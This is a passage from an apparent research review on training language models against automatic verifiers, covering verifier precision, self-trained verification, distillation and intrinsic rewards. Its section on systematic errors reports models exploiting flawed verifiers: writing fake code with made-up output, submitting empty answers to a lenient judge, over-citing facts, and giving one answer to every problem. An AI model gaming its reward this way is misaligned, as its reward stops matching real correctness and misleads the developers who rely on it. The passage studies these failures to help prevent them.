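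GRPO can still learn when only 7% of the accepted solutions are correct, because it compares all the attempts instead of just copying the accepted ones. In the 2% example, the average reward is 0.21. Correct attempts average 0.7, which gives them an average advantage of about +1.2. Wrong attempts average 0.2, which gives them an average advantage of about −0.02. Wrong attempts still receive most of the total reward because there are so many of them, but each one becomes slightly less likely on average.

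A user who wants one good answer can't rely on this averaging. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the chance of success when a system makes N attempts at a problem and picks at random among those that the verifier accepts. If s is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, this chance is

precision × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The second factor is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. In the 2% example, this probability reaches 99% after 20 attempts, so the success rate levels off at about 7%. After 100 attempts, there is an 87% chance that at least one is correct, but the system still submits a wrong answer 93% of the time. Consulting several verifiers may not help much either. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

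Some training methods also depend on precision, because they train the model to imitate every answer the verifier accepts, including wrong ones. Song and colleagues' models, for example, learned only from answers that passed a filter.

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing only the check that selected the training data. A model with 14 billion parameters wrote 888 complete video-game projects from short descriptions. A strict check accepted the 73 that launched without errors, while a lenient check, which ignored many errors, accepted 887. They then trained the model separately on 67 projects accepted by each check. Before this training, 8.8% of the model's projects for new kinds of game launched without errors. Training on projects from the strict check raised that to 13.6%, while training on projects from the lenient check left it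 nearly unchanged at 8.6%.

The swap shows that the filter matters, but it can't separate the effect of precision from that of J, because the lenient check's J was also practically zero. It accepted all of the working projects and 814 of the 815 broken ones. Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects in a further experiment on programming problems. They hid three quarters of each problem's correct solutions from the filter, which lowered its J from 1 to 0.25, and filled a training set of the same size from the remaining quarter. Accuracy on new problems fell by only 0.03 percentage points. When they instead replaced a quarter of the training solutions with wrong ones, accuracy fell by 1.58 points. The gain from training was also nearly proportional to precision: 7.4 points when every solution was correct, 3.6 when half were and 1.9 when a quarter were.

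Missing correct solutions did so little harm partly because the model had made 48 attempts at each problem, which left plenty of other correct solutions to train on. If only one or two attempts at a problem are correct, a filter that discards most correct solutions could leave nothing to train on.

With GRPO, false negatives are no longer harmless, because a wrong rejection pushes the model away from a correct solution. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO, with J set to 0.75 for both kinds of error. On the training problems, 62.9% of attempts were correct with false positives and 60.8% with false negatives, compared with 69.6% under a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues' formula predicts this order for a model that is right more than half the time, although the difference on new problems was too small to be sure of. Gupta and Joshi list an open disagreement over whether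 developers should aim for high precision or high J. These results suggest that the answer depends largely on the training method.

Developers can also choose a training method that suits the verifier. When Qwen3-4B judged its own solutions to olympiad problems, it rejected only 12.5% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.1. But 95.8% of the solutions it rejected were wrong, so Xu and colleagues trained only on rejections. Their method makes rejected attempts less likely and treats accepted ones as unlabelled. Averaged over five benchmarks, it raised the model's pass@16 from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO reached 48.9%. On the olympiad problems, where the verifier rarely rejected anything, the gain was only 1.6 points.

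### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

Real verifiers rarely make purely random errors. They may, for instance, accept any answer in a certain format, or any program that passes an incomplete set of tests. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied these errors, which they call *systematic*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, so the researchers could add one specific error to a perfect verifier and track the model's true accuracy. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B, which got 20.6% of the sums right before training.

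| Error added to the verifier | Correct after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any solution containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any solution containing "python" | 0.6% |

Random errors did little harm to this model, even at a rate of 50%. They did more harm to a second model, OLMo3-7B, which fell from 93.5% to 87.4% with random false positives and to 80.0% with random false negatives. The systematic false positives did much more harm to both models.

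The two trigger words had different effects because the model wrote different things along with them. A model that learned to write "Certainly" put it at the start of a mostly sound calculation. Once nearly every solution contained the word, nearly every solution earned the reward, and GRPO-style training had no differences in reward left to learn from. A model that learned to write "python" wrote something that looked like code and then made up its output, so the reward taught it to stop doing the arithmetic.

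To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues ran the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases. They measured how often the untrained model used each phrase and whether solutions containing it were more or less accurate than average. Rewarding a common phrase associated with less accurate solutions led to collapse. When they rewarded "reason step by", for example, the model ended up repeating the prompt. Rare phrases associated with less accurate solutions mostly disappeared and did little damage, while phrases associated with more accurate solutions tended to produce a plateau.

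An average error rate measured before training is not enough to predict any of this, because the FPR depends on which wrong solutions the model writes, and training changes those. When the verifier accepted near misses, its FPR rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. A verifier with a lower average error rate before training can even be the worse one to train with. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses so that the verifier accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it ended worse, probably because the reward now favoured consistent overestimates or underestimates.

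Systematic false negatives did less harm, since a model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. But a model can't avoid false negatives if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of problems.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. In one experiment they describe, ten training runs used the same kind of judge on the same mathematics problems. Five collapsed, mostly because the model discovered that the judge accepted empty answers. In another, incomplete tests for short programs inflated the training reward by more than 8 points, but the model never learned to exploit them and its accuracy on new problems didn't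 suffer. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer can also end in collapse. Verifiers tend to accept more wrong solutions as the generator gets stronger.

Some results don't fit the theory even when the errors are random. Flipping the rewards on 40% of questions barely hurt Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J was still 0.4. Completely random rewards, which have a J of zero, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a popular benchmark. Researchers still disagree about why, but one possibility is that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems.

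The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. The models rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several central results each come from a single training run or a single pairing of model and judge. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model, but again on arithmetic problems and with errors they designed themselves.

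It may be possible to identify a dangerous verifier before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which facts determined the decision. One flawed verifier rewarded explanations for citing enough facts but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite nearly everything, and its reward reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had tested each verifier on prepared explanations to see how often it preferred the worse of two and whether it scored too generously. Together with a short pilot run, these tests predicted the kind of failure that followed, but they didn't reliably predict its severity. They also require a set of examples whose true scores are known.

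Waiting for signs of trouble during training is riskier. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a language model whose reward from the verifier rose while fewer of its answers were correct. They also prove that no analysis of the verifier's verdicts can reliably detect this. If the verifier would give the same verdicts whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, training would produce the same records in both cases, however detailed they were. Detecting the problem therefore requires information from outside the verifier, which Moya and colleagues get by auditing a sample of the accepted answers for correctness.

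## Can a model learn to find errors by first seeing a reference solution?

The most common information a verifier gets from outside is a known answer, which can do more than show whether a final result is right. A model may be able to find the mistake in a flawed solution by comparing it with a correct one. Self-trained verification (STV) tries to use these comparisons to train the model to find mistakes without a reference.

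Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2024) used known answers to locate errors. It cut a solution after each step, had a model complete it several times, and scored the step by how often the completions reached the known answer. On the sequence problem, suppose that five of eight completions reach 1347 from the end of step 2, but none do from the end of step 3. The error is then probably in step 3, and no person has had to read the solution to find it. But a faulty step can score well if later steps repair it, and every step scores zero on a problem that the model never solves. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai et al., 2026) cites evidence that such automatic labels generalise worse than labels from people or from a language-model judge. A step score also gives the generator no explanation of the error.

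### A teacher that has seen the reference

STV uses one model in two roles, each with its own prompt. The *student*, the verifier that will eventually work alone, reads a problem and a generator's solution. The *privileged teacher* also reads the reference solution. Wu and Raghunathan expect the teacher to judge better because it only has to compare the generator's solution with one known to be right, while the student has to work out the mathematics.

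The student learns from the teacher through *on-policy distillation*:

1. The generator writes solutions to the training problems.
2. The student reads a solution, without the reference, and writes a verdict and a critique.
3. At each token of that text (a word or part of a word), the teacher computes its own probabilities for what should come next. It doesn't write a critique itself.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

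The loss measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If p is the student's distribution, q is the teacher's and m is the average of the two, then

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p · ln(p/m) over all possible tokens. Suppose the student is about to give its verdict on the answer 1010, with an 80% probability of "correct" and 20% of "incorrect". The teacher, which can see 1347, puts these at 10% and 90%. The divergence is then about 0.28. If training moves the student to 30% and 70%, it falls to about 0.03. It is zero when the two agree completely and can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The ordinary KL divergence has no such ceiling, so a single token on which the models disagree wildly can dominate it.

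A more obvious design is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the student learns to imitate critiques that the teacher wrote. Wu and Raghunathan tried this and saw no gain. They suspect this was because the student trained only on the teacher's text, so when its own critiques drifted from the teacher's wording, it faced situations that training hadn't covered. On-policy distillation avoids this problem because the student always learns from its own text, but Wu and Raghunathan don't claim that it is better in general.

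The known answer also allows a direct check of the verdict. The student earns a reward of 1 if it accepts a solution with the right answer or rejects one with a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. The complete loss is

L(STV) = L(distillation) + λ · L(verdict)

where λ sets the weight of the verdict term. After training, the student works without the teacher or any references.

Ideally, a student that imitates a better-informed teacher learns where to look for mistakes, but it could also learn to write as if it knew the answer. If the teacher predicts that a critique will name 1347 as the correct limit, the loss pushes the student to name that number without having derived it. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the related *imitation gap*, which arises when a model learns from an expert with more information and then has to act without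 that information.

The sample critiques that Wu and Raghunathan published contain some of both. One problem concerns a watch that loses 2½ minutes a day. Someone sets it correctly at 1 p.m. on 15 March, and the task is to find how far behind it is when it shows 9 a.m. on 21 March. The generator counted 140 hours on the watch and multiplied by the daily loss. This is slightly wrong, because a slow watch shows less time than has passed. The trained verifier rejected the solution, but its critique first called the 140 hours incorrect and then gave 140 hours as the correct figure. It then identified the real error, that the correction should depend on the actual elapsed time. The untrained verifier's critique ended by endorsing the wrong answer.

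In a geometry problem, the generator assumed without justification that a triangle was equilateral. As with the sequence problem, the trained verifier correctly identified the mistake but gave only vague advice on fixing it. It recommended coordinate geometry and vectors, although there is a much shorter route. The triangle's sides are parallel to those of the right-angled triangle in the question, so the two have the same shape.

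### A worked solution or only an answer?

A worked solution gives the teacher more information than a bare answer. For example, an answer of 1347 shows that 1010 is wrong, while a worked solution also shows that later terms carry more weight. But worked solutions are harder to obtain.

Wu and Raghunathan don't make clear whether the reference is a final answer or a full worked solution. They define it as the "ground-truth answer" but also call it the reference solution. The verdict reward compares it with the generator's solution, which only makes sense for a final answer. But one of their comparison methods starts the generator off with the first half of the reference solution, which requires worked text. Their mathematics problems come from DAPO, a public collection that supplies a final answer for each problem, so any worked solutions probably came from elsewhere. The sample critiques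 don't clarify this, because the student wrote them without any reference.

The reference solution is probably a worked solution, given the comparison method. If so, STV needs more detailed data than ordinary RLVR does, and developers couldn't apply it directly to the many problem sets that list only answers.

### How much the trained verifier helps

Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier. They kept only DAPO problems that the model solved in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts. The "Hard" bin contains the problems it solved at least once, and the "Hardest" bin contains those it never solved. They trained on both bins together and removed test problems that closely resembled a training problem, which left about 150 test problems per bin. On each test problem, they ran 32 independent verification–refinement loops of up to 20 rounds.

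With the trained verifier, the final solution was correct in 5.5% of loops on the Hardest problems and 27.4% on the Hard ones, compared with 20.6% on the Hard ones with an untrained 8B verifier. Wu and Raghunathan summarise the gain as a rough doubling, but accuracy on the Hard problems rose by about a third, so the doubling can only apply to the Hardest problems. The absolute numbers there are small, with about 260 correct loops out of 4,800.

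Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large as the system's 8B model, solved 2.7% of the Hardest problems and 17.8% of the Hard ones without a verifier. Comparing these results with the system's shows that checking can substitute for size, but the two didn't use equal amounts of computing. A loop that runs to the end produces 21 solutions, which on an 8B model take roughly as much computing as five solutions from a 32B model, even before counting the critiques.

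The other ways of training a verifier did much worse in the same loop:

- Rewarding only correct verdicts helped marginally.
- Rewarding critiques that a separate model judged to be good, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does with its meta-verifier, had little effect. Wu and Raghunathan didn't have DeepSeek's meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 in its place, so this is a test of the general idea and not of that system.
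- Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's critiques brought no gain.

The weak result for verdict rewards contrasts with that of Chen and colleagues, who found clear benefits from training models on verdicts alone. Their models used the verdicts differently, however. Besides solving problems better, the trained models could use their verdicts to improve a majority vote among several answers. Voting only requires information about which answers to trust, while the generator in a refinement loop also needs information about what to change.

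Smaller verifiers benefited too. After STV, a 4B verifier brought the 8B generator to 26.4% on the Hard problems, nearly as high as with the 8B verifier. A 1.7B verifier brought it to 21.7%, about the same as with the untrained 8B verifier. A developer could therefore do much of the checking with a model half the size of the generator.

The largest gains came on SciKnowEval, a set of questions about chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. Wu and Raghunathan sorted the questions into bins in the same way. The table gives the percentage correct.

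| System | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, STV verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0 | 23.6 |

The format of the questions could explain a lot of the fourteenfold improvement. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the SciKnowEval questions in another study as multiple-choice, but Wu and Raghunathan don't specify which format they used. Suppose each question has four options and the generator keeps choosing the same wrong one. A rejection rules out that option, so a blind guess among the other three is right a third of the time. A verifier with good verdicts could therefore raise accuracy a lot, even if its critiques contained no science. Guessing this way doesn't work on a mathematics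 problem whose answer could be any whole number.

### Better verdicts or better critiques?

STV trains the verdict and the critique together, so either could be responsible for the gains. There is good evidence that the verdicts improved. At the same *coverage* (the share of solutions accepted by a given round), the trained verifier's precision was about three to five times as high as the untrained one's. Its precision also rose from round to round, while extra rounds did not make the untrained verifier's acceptances more reliable. This gain in precision may be the most valuable result for a user who wants one trustworthy answer.

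To measure the effect of the critiques alone, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with perfect ones, which a program computed from the known answers. In the baseline, the only feedback on a rejected solution was that it appeared to be incorrect. This baseline already includes the benefit of stopping as soon as an answer is right, which had inflated earlier claims about self-correction. On the Hard problems, adding the untrained verifier's critiques raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and replacing these with the trained verifier's critiques raised it by another 3.2 points.

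The training improved the critiques, but even the untrained model's critiques were useful when the verdicts came from another source. STV's full gain on the Hard problems was 6.8 points. If the effects are roughly additive, better critiques account for about half of that gain and better verdicts for the rest. They may not be additive, though, because a perfect verdict also changes which solutions the generator has to revise.

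A comparison with plain resampling supports the same conclusion. In resampling, the generator writes several independent solutions instead of revising one, and submits one that the verifier accepts. For the same number of solutions, revising beat resampling with the original Qwen3-8B, but not with a copy that Wu and Raghunathan had trained by standard RLVR until it stopped improving. They suggest that this copy never learned to use feedback because it had practised only first attempts, which would limit how much a critique could help it.

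### Training the generator inside the loop

*Verifier-in-the-loop training* (ViL) addresses that weakness by moving the loop into the generator's training. At the end of each loop, a program compares the final answer with the known answer, and the reward depends only on this comparison. Only the generator is updated, while the verifier, which has already been through STV, stays frozen.

ViL could help with groups in which every attempt fails, which give GRPO no training signal. Suppose a generator solves a problem 2% of the time. A group of eight attempts then has an 85% chance of containing no correct one. If critiques raise the success rate at the end of the loop to 10%, that chance drops to 43%, so many more groups contain a correct attempt to compare with the failed ones. An unreliable critique also does less damage than an unreliable reward would, because it can waste an attempt but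 can't make a wrong final answer earn the reward.

Wu and Raghunathan started from the copy of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under RLVR. ViL made it better at revising, as one would expect. On the Hardest problems, the final solution was correct in 27.3% of loops, compared with 16.1% for a copy given additional standard RLVR instead. More surprisingly, the ViL-trained model's first attempts also improved, before any feedback from a verifier. Their accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard ones. Extending standard RLVR brought no gain.

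Wu and Raghunathan suggest that learning from critiques teaches more general reasoning skills. A simpler possibility, compatible with theirs, is that the reward also reinforces good first attempts. This would happen if the reward reinforces everything the generator wrote in a successful loop, since a loop can succeed because the first attempt was right and the verifier accepted it.

The comparison with extended RLVR may also be less even than it looks. Wu and Raghunathan say in one place that the two methods used the same number of training steps and in another that they used the same computing power. A ViL step can involve several solutions per attempt, while a standard RLVR step involves one, so the two descriptions don't obviously match. But the RLVR run had already levelled off, so more computing power would probably not have changed much.

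In a further experiment they varied how the generator's training used the reference solutions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two bins.

| How the generator trained | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLVR | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| ViL, with the generator checking itself | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| ViL, with the STV verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

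On first attempts, ViL gained 7.5 points with the STV verifier and 6.1 with self-checking. Most of the improvement therefore comes from practising in a loop, and little from the trained verifier. The trained verifier matters more after 20 rounds, when it adds about four points.

Wu and Raghunathan describe the self-checking version as using "no oracle anywhere in the pipeline" (an oracle is a source of known answers). No model sees a reference solution in this version, but the reward still depends on comparing the final answer with a known one, so every training problem needs an answer. The experiment shows that ViL can do without worked solutions or STV, but not that a generator can improve this way on problems nobody has solved.

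Self-training often makes a model's solutions less varied, as happened when Song and colleagues trained models on the models' own filtered answers. In this loop, pass@k generally rose over the first ten rounds. For large k, it eventually declined, and the decline tended to start later on harder problems.

### Scoring a solution and searching it for errors

STV relies on the idea that a model judges better when it can see a reference. Maniparambil and colleagues examined this idea in *on-policy self-distillation*, a related method for training generators. The student writes a solution, and a copy of the same model with the reference in its prompt computes what it would have predicted at each token. The differences between these predictions and the student's solution are supposed to show the student where it went wrong.

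To test this, Maniparambil and colleagues collected wrong solutions to mathematics problems and to "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. One language model marked the sentences where the reasoning failed, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 both had to confirm each mark. For some solutions, Claude Sonnet 5 had also made the marks, so GPT-5.2 was the only independent judge. At the marked sentences, a useful teacher should shift its probabilities more than it does elsewhere, and it should lower the probability of what the student wrote.

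Any solution in the prompt changes a model's probabilities somewhat, so they subtracted the effect of a placebo, a reference solution of similar length to a different problem. Then they compared the 20 tokens after the first error with similar stretches after sound sentences in the same solution. They expressed the difference in standard deviations of the teacher's reaction in the stretches after sound sentences.

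The teacher's extra shift at the error was small, between −0.17 and +0.21 standard deviations across three models (Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B) and three sets of problems. Averaged over a whole solution, the shift also didn't reliably separate correct solutions from wrong ones to the same problem. Using the larger Qwen3-8B as the teacher for the smallest model didn't help.

The result changed when the teacher's prompt contained a critique of the solution instead of the reference. With critiques by GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the shift at the error was between +0.63 and +1.20 standard deviations. With critiques that each model had written of its own solutions, it was between +0.13 and +0.54. All the critics had seen the reference. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding an error takes a search, which a model can do while writing but not while only scoring someone else's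 text. On solutions where people had marked the first error, the reference again had little effect and a critique by GPT-5 had a large one, so the pattern doesn't depend on language models marking the errors.

However, a critic can still miss the error when it has the reference solution. The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions for which the critic quoted text within five sentences of a confirmed error.

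| Solutions by | Critic | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5.2 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 26 | 22 | 27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 18 | 21 |
| Olmo-3-7B | GPT-5.2 | 39 | 45 | 55 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Olmo-3-7B | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Olmo-3-32B | GPT-5.2 | 33 | 38 | 56 |
| Olmo-3-32B | Olmo-3-32B | 8 | 11 | 21 |

GPT-5.2 achieved all the high rates. Models that criticised their own solutions came near an error in at most about a fifth of cases, even though they had the reference, were told the answer was wrong, and could list up to five errors. Maniparambil and colleagues give no rate for guessing, but it can be roughly estimated. The Qwen solutions run to about 500 sentences, so at least one of five randomly picked sentences would fall within five sentences of a single error about 10% of the time, and more often if the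 solution contained several errors. For the longer Olmo solutions, the figure is nearer 5%. The self-critics therefore did only modestly better than chance, if at all. Some of the misses occurred because these models often paraphrased a sentence instead of quoting it, as the format required.

A self-critique can still be useful, as one example shows. Asked for the residue of sin(1/z) at its poles, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned that the function has no poles and answered 0. Its critique correctly explained that the function has an *essential singularity*, a different kind of singular point, where the residue is 1. But the critique quoted only the final answer and a line from its own prompt, so it explained the mistake without locating it. When Maniparambil and colleagues removed parts of GPT-5.2's critiques, they found that the quotations mainly determined where the teacher reacted, while the explanations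 mainly determined whether it moved away from the error.

Critiques written with the reference in view also helped a model recover from its errors. Olmo-3-32B critiqued 55 of its own failed solutions to the harder mathematics problems, then resumed each from the first sentence its critique had flagged. On problems it hadn't solved in eight ordinary attempts, 9.3% of the resumed solutions were correct, compared with 4.3% in a control that resumed from a fixed point with only a cue to correct the reasoning. The gain is hard to attribute to the content of the critiques alone, because the two conditions also differed in where the model restarted, and only 19 problems were involved.

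### What this means for self-trained verification

Maniparambil and colleagues' result is directly relevant to STV, because STV's teacher also scores text it didn't write. But the text is a critique in STV and was a solution in their tests. This difference makes the teacher's task easier in some places and leaves it hard in others.

Judging whether a solution is correct is easier than locating an error in it, because the teacher only has to compare the final answer with the reference. Maniparambil and colleagues' data suggest that a model can use the answer this way even while scoring. They trained a simple classifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones using the reactions of a Qwen3-8B teacher. On the harder mathematics problems, the classifier ranked a random correct solution above a random wrong one 85% of the time when the teacher had seen only the final answer, and 64% of the time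 when it had seen a full reference solution (guessing would achieve 50%). This suggests that a worked solution may distract the teacher when only a verdict is needed.

The teacher's task becomes hard when the critique has to name the faulty step. To give that step a high probability, the teacher must have at least roughly located the error, without first writing out a comparison. It may manage this when the reference and the solution differ in an obvious way, for example if one uses a weighted average and the other a plain one. The student's text can also help, because if it mentions several possible mistakes, the teacher only has to recognise the right one. But when a long solution contains a subtle slip, the teacher may be little better than the student at finding it. This could explain why the trained verifier's published critiques are sometimes vague, although an 8B student might write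 vague critiques under any teacher.

The supervised version of STV, in which the teacher writes its own critiques, failed, which suggests that scoring isn't the whole problem. Wu and Raghunathan's explanation is that the student can't cope with text unlike its own. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The teacher could instead write a private critique first, then refer to it when scoring the student's. This would combine the advantages of writing and scoring critiques, and is close to what Maniparambil and colleagues do for generators.

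Research on generators also suggests a control for STV in which the teacher is given a reference solution to an unrelated problem. Wu and Raghunathan report no such run. Adhinarta and colleagues re-examined a method in which Qwen3-8B learned to solve mathematics problems from a copy of itself that was given the reference solution. The reference hardly changed the copy's probabilities. Most of the benefit came from the copy running in a mode that reasons at length, a habit the student picked up. Without the control, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit of STV's distillation comes from the content of the references and how much from other effects of a longer prompt.

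Adhinarta and colleagues also found that this kind of training can fail to carry over to new problems. They trained three models on programming problems, using a teacher that had seen a successful solution and the results of running the student's program. On problems outside the training set, accuracy fell by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while ordinary GRPO raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points. Wu and Raghunathan tested their verifier on new problems, after removing close matches to the training set, so memorised answers can't explain their results in the same way.

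A teacher that reacts only weakly at the errors can still be useful. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on larger ones. Adding a teacher that could see the reference solution while scoring raised accuracy by 5.8 points over GRPO alone, slightly more than the 5.5 points from adding critiques by GPT-5 mini. Using both raised it by 9.7 points, from 50.9% to 60.6%, and the model's own critiques achieved most of that gain. At least in this small experiment, their tests of where a teacher reacts didn't predict how much its signal would help in training.

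Models may also be able to learn to score with a reference. *VASPO* (2026) trained models to predict, at each point in a solution, whether it would end up correct. Those that could see the answer or a worked solution made better predictions than those that couldn't. They had learned from thousands of solutions that a program had marked as right or wrong, whereas the teachers in Maniparambil and colleagues' tests had no such practice. STV's verdict reward gives the student this practice, but Wu and Raghunathan describe no equivalent training for the teacher.

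## Can a model's own uncertainty replace a grade?

Self-trained verification needs a known answer for every training problem. Several research groups have tried to do without known answers by rewarding a model for being sure of its own. Such an *intrinsic reward* comes only from the model's outputs or probabilities, so a developer can compute it for any problem, including one that nobody has solved. The reward is a good guide only if the model is right more often when it is sure.

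### Confidence and agreement

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts intrinsic rewards into two families. *Confidence* rewards use the probabilities the model gave to tokens while writing a solution. *Agreement* rewards compare the final answers of several solutions to the same problem. In the table, a solution has n tokens, yₜ is the token at position t, and πₜ is the model's probability distribution at that position. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and U is the distribution that gives every token the same probability.

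| Reward | Family | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Confidence | −(1/n) Σ H(πₜ) |
| Average log-probability | Confidence | (1/n) Σ ln πₜ(yₜ) |
| Sequence probability | Confidence | π₁(y₁) × π₂(y₂) × … × πₙ(yₙ) |
| Self-certainty | Confidence | (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ πₜ) |
| Majority vote | Agreement | 1 if the answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 |
| Semantic clusters | Agreement | The share of attempts whose answers have the same meaning |

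Suppose only two tokens are possible. If each has a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69 and the self-certainty is 0. At 99% and 1%, the entropy falls to 0.06 and the self-certainty rises to 1.61. The confidence rewards are all higher in the second case, but solution length affects them differently. If every token in a solution has a probability of 90%, the sequence probability is 35% for a 10-token solution and 0.003% for a 100-token solution, while the average log-probability is the same for both.

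Suppose the reward is agreement, and six of eight attempts at the sequence problem again answer 1010 while the other two correctly answer 1347. A majority vote gives each wrong attempt a reward of 1 and each correct one 0, while semantic clusters give them 0.75 and 0.25. Because GRPO rescales rewards within a group, both methods give each wrong attempt an advantage of +0.58 and each correct one −1.73. As a verifier, the vote has a J of −1 on this problem, the worst possible value, and a J of 1 on a problem where the majority is right.

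### Why the rewards sharpen a model

He and colleagues worked out what repeated training on a majority vote does to a model. In each round, training seeks the highest average reward minus β times the KL distance from the current model. For a fixed reward r, the best new model gives each solution y the probability

π′(y) = π(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π(y) is its current probability and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is e^(1/β) for every solution that ends in the majority answer and 1 for every other solution. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, one full update therefore gives

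p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each update multiplies the majority answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and 40% of the probability on the majority answer, three full updates raise its share to about 64%, 83% and 93%. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the majority answer is 1010, and the correct answer, 1347, starts with 30%, the same three updates cut the correct answer's share to about 3.5%.

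Real training takes a partial step in each round, so it moves more slowly in the same direction. He et al. prove that p approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and every step covers at least a minimum fraction of the full update. They call the result *sharpening*, because probability concentrates on the answer that was already most likely. They checked both assumptions by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 attempts per round. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

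The KL distance in this derivation is measured from the current model, so the penalty never pulls the model back toward the original model. If it were measured from the original model, as in Tulu 3's formula, the example would stop at 64%. But developers usually choose a much smaller β. At 0.005, a value that He and colleagues tested, 1/β is 200 and the example would stop at practically 100%.

The proof covers only the majority vote. For rewards that rise with a solution's probability, He and colleagues sketch a proof. The sketch doesn't cover self-certainty, because a very unlikely solution can also score highly on that measure.

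### Early gains and later collapse

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems from the DAPO collection, one using true answers and the other using a majority vote. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote copy at first did as well as the other or better. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

He and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the sampling temperature, the number of attempts, the size of each update batch and the KL penalty for five intrinsic rewards. Training eventually made the model worse under nearly all settings. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. Adding a KL penalty to the majority-vote run delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. More attempts per problem make a vote more reliable,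 but they also made the model collapse sooner. With 32 attempts, it collapsed within 180 steps, while runs with eight or fewer got through the first pass without collapsing.

The rewards failed in different ways:

- Majority vote and self-certainty declined slowly. In some settings self-certainty didn't collapse at all, but it also brought little improvement.
- Sequence probability made solutions shorter and shorter, as its formula would suggest.
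- Token entropy and average log-probability led to repetition, because a model can predict repeated text with great confidence.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had found much the same with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* Majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new competition problems. With two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy matched that from training on true answers. With the third and hardest, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then fell. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few incoherent tokens and the answer 1.

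Sharpening alone can't explain this fall. If the model settled on its first majority answer to every problem, its accuracy on the training problems would end at that of the original majority vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single attempt. The proof considers one problem at a time, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. On hard problems, this is easier than agreeing on a real solution. Giving the same answer everywhere also breaks the assumption that the majority answer never changes, since the majority answer to the sequence problem becomes 1 instead of 1010. Once all attempts agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward does nothing to reverse the change.

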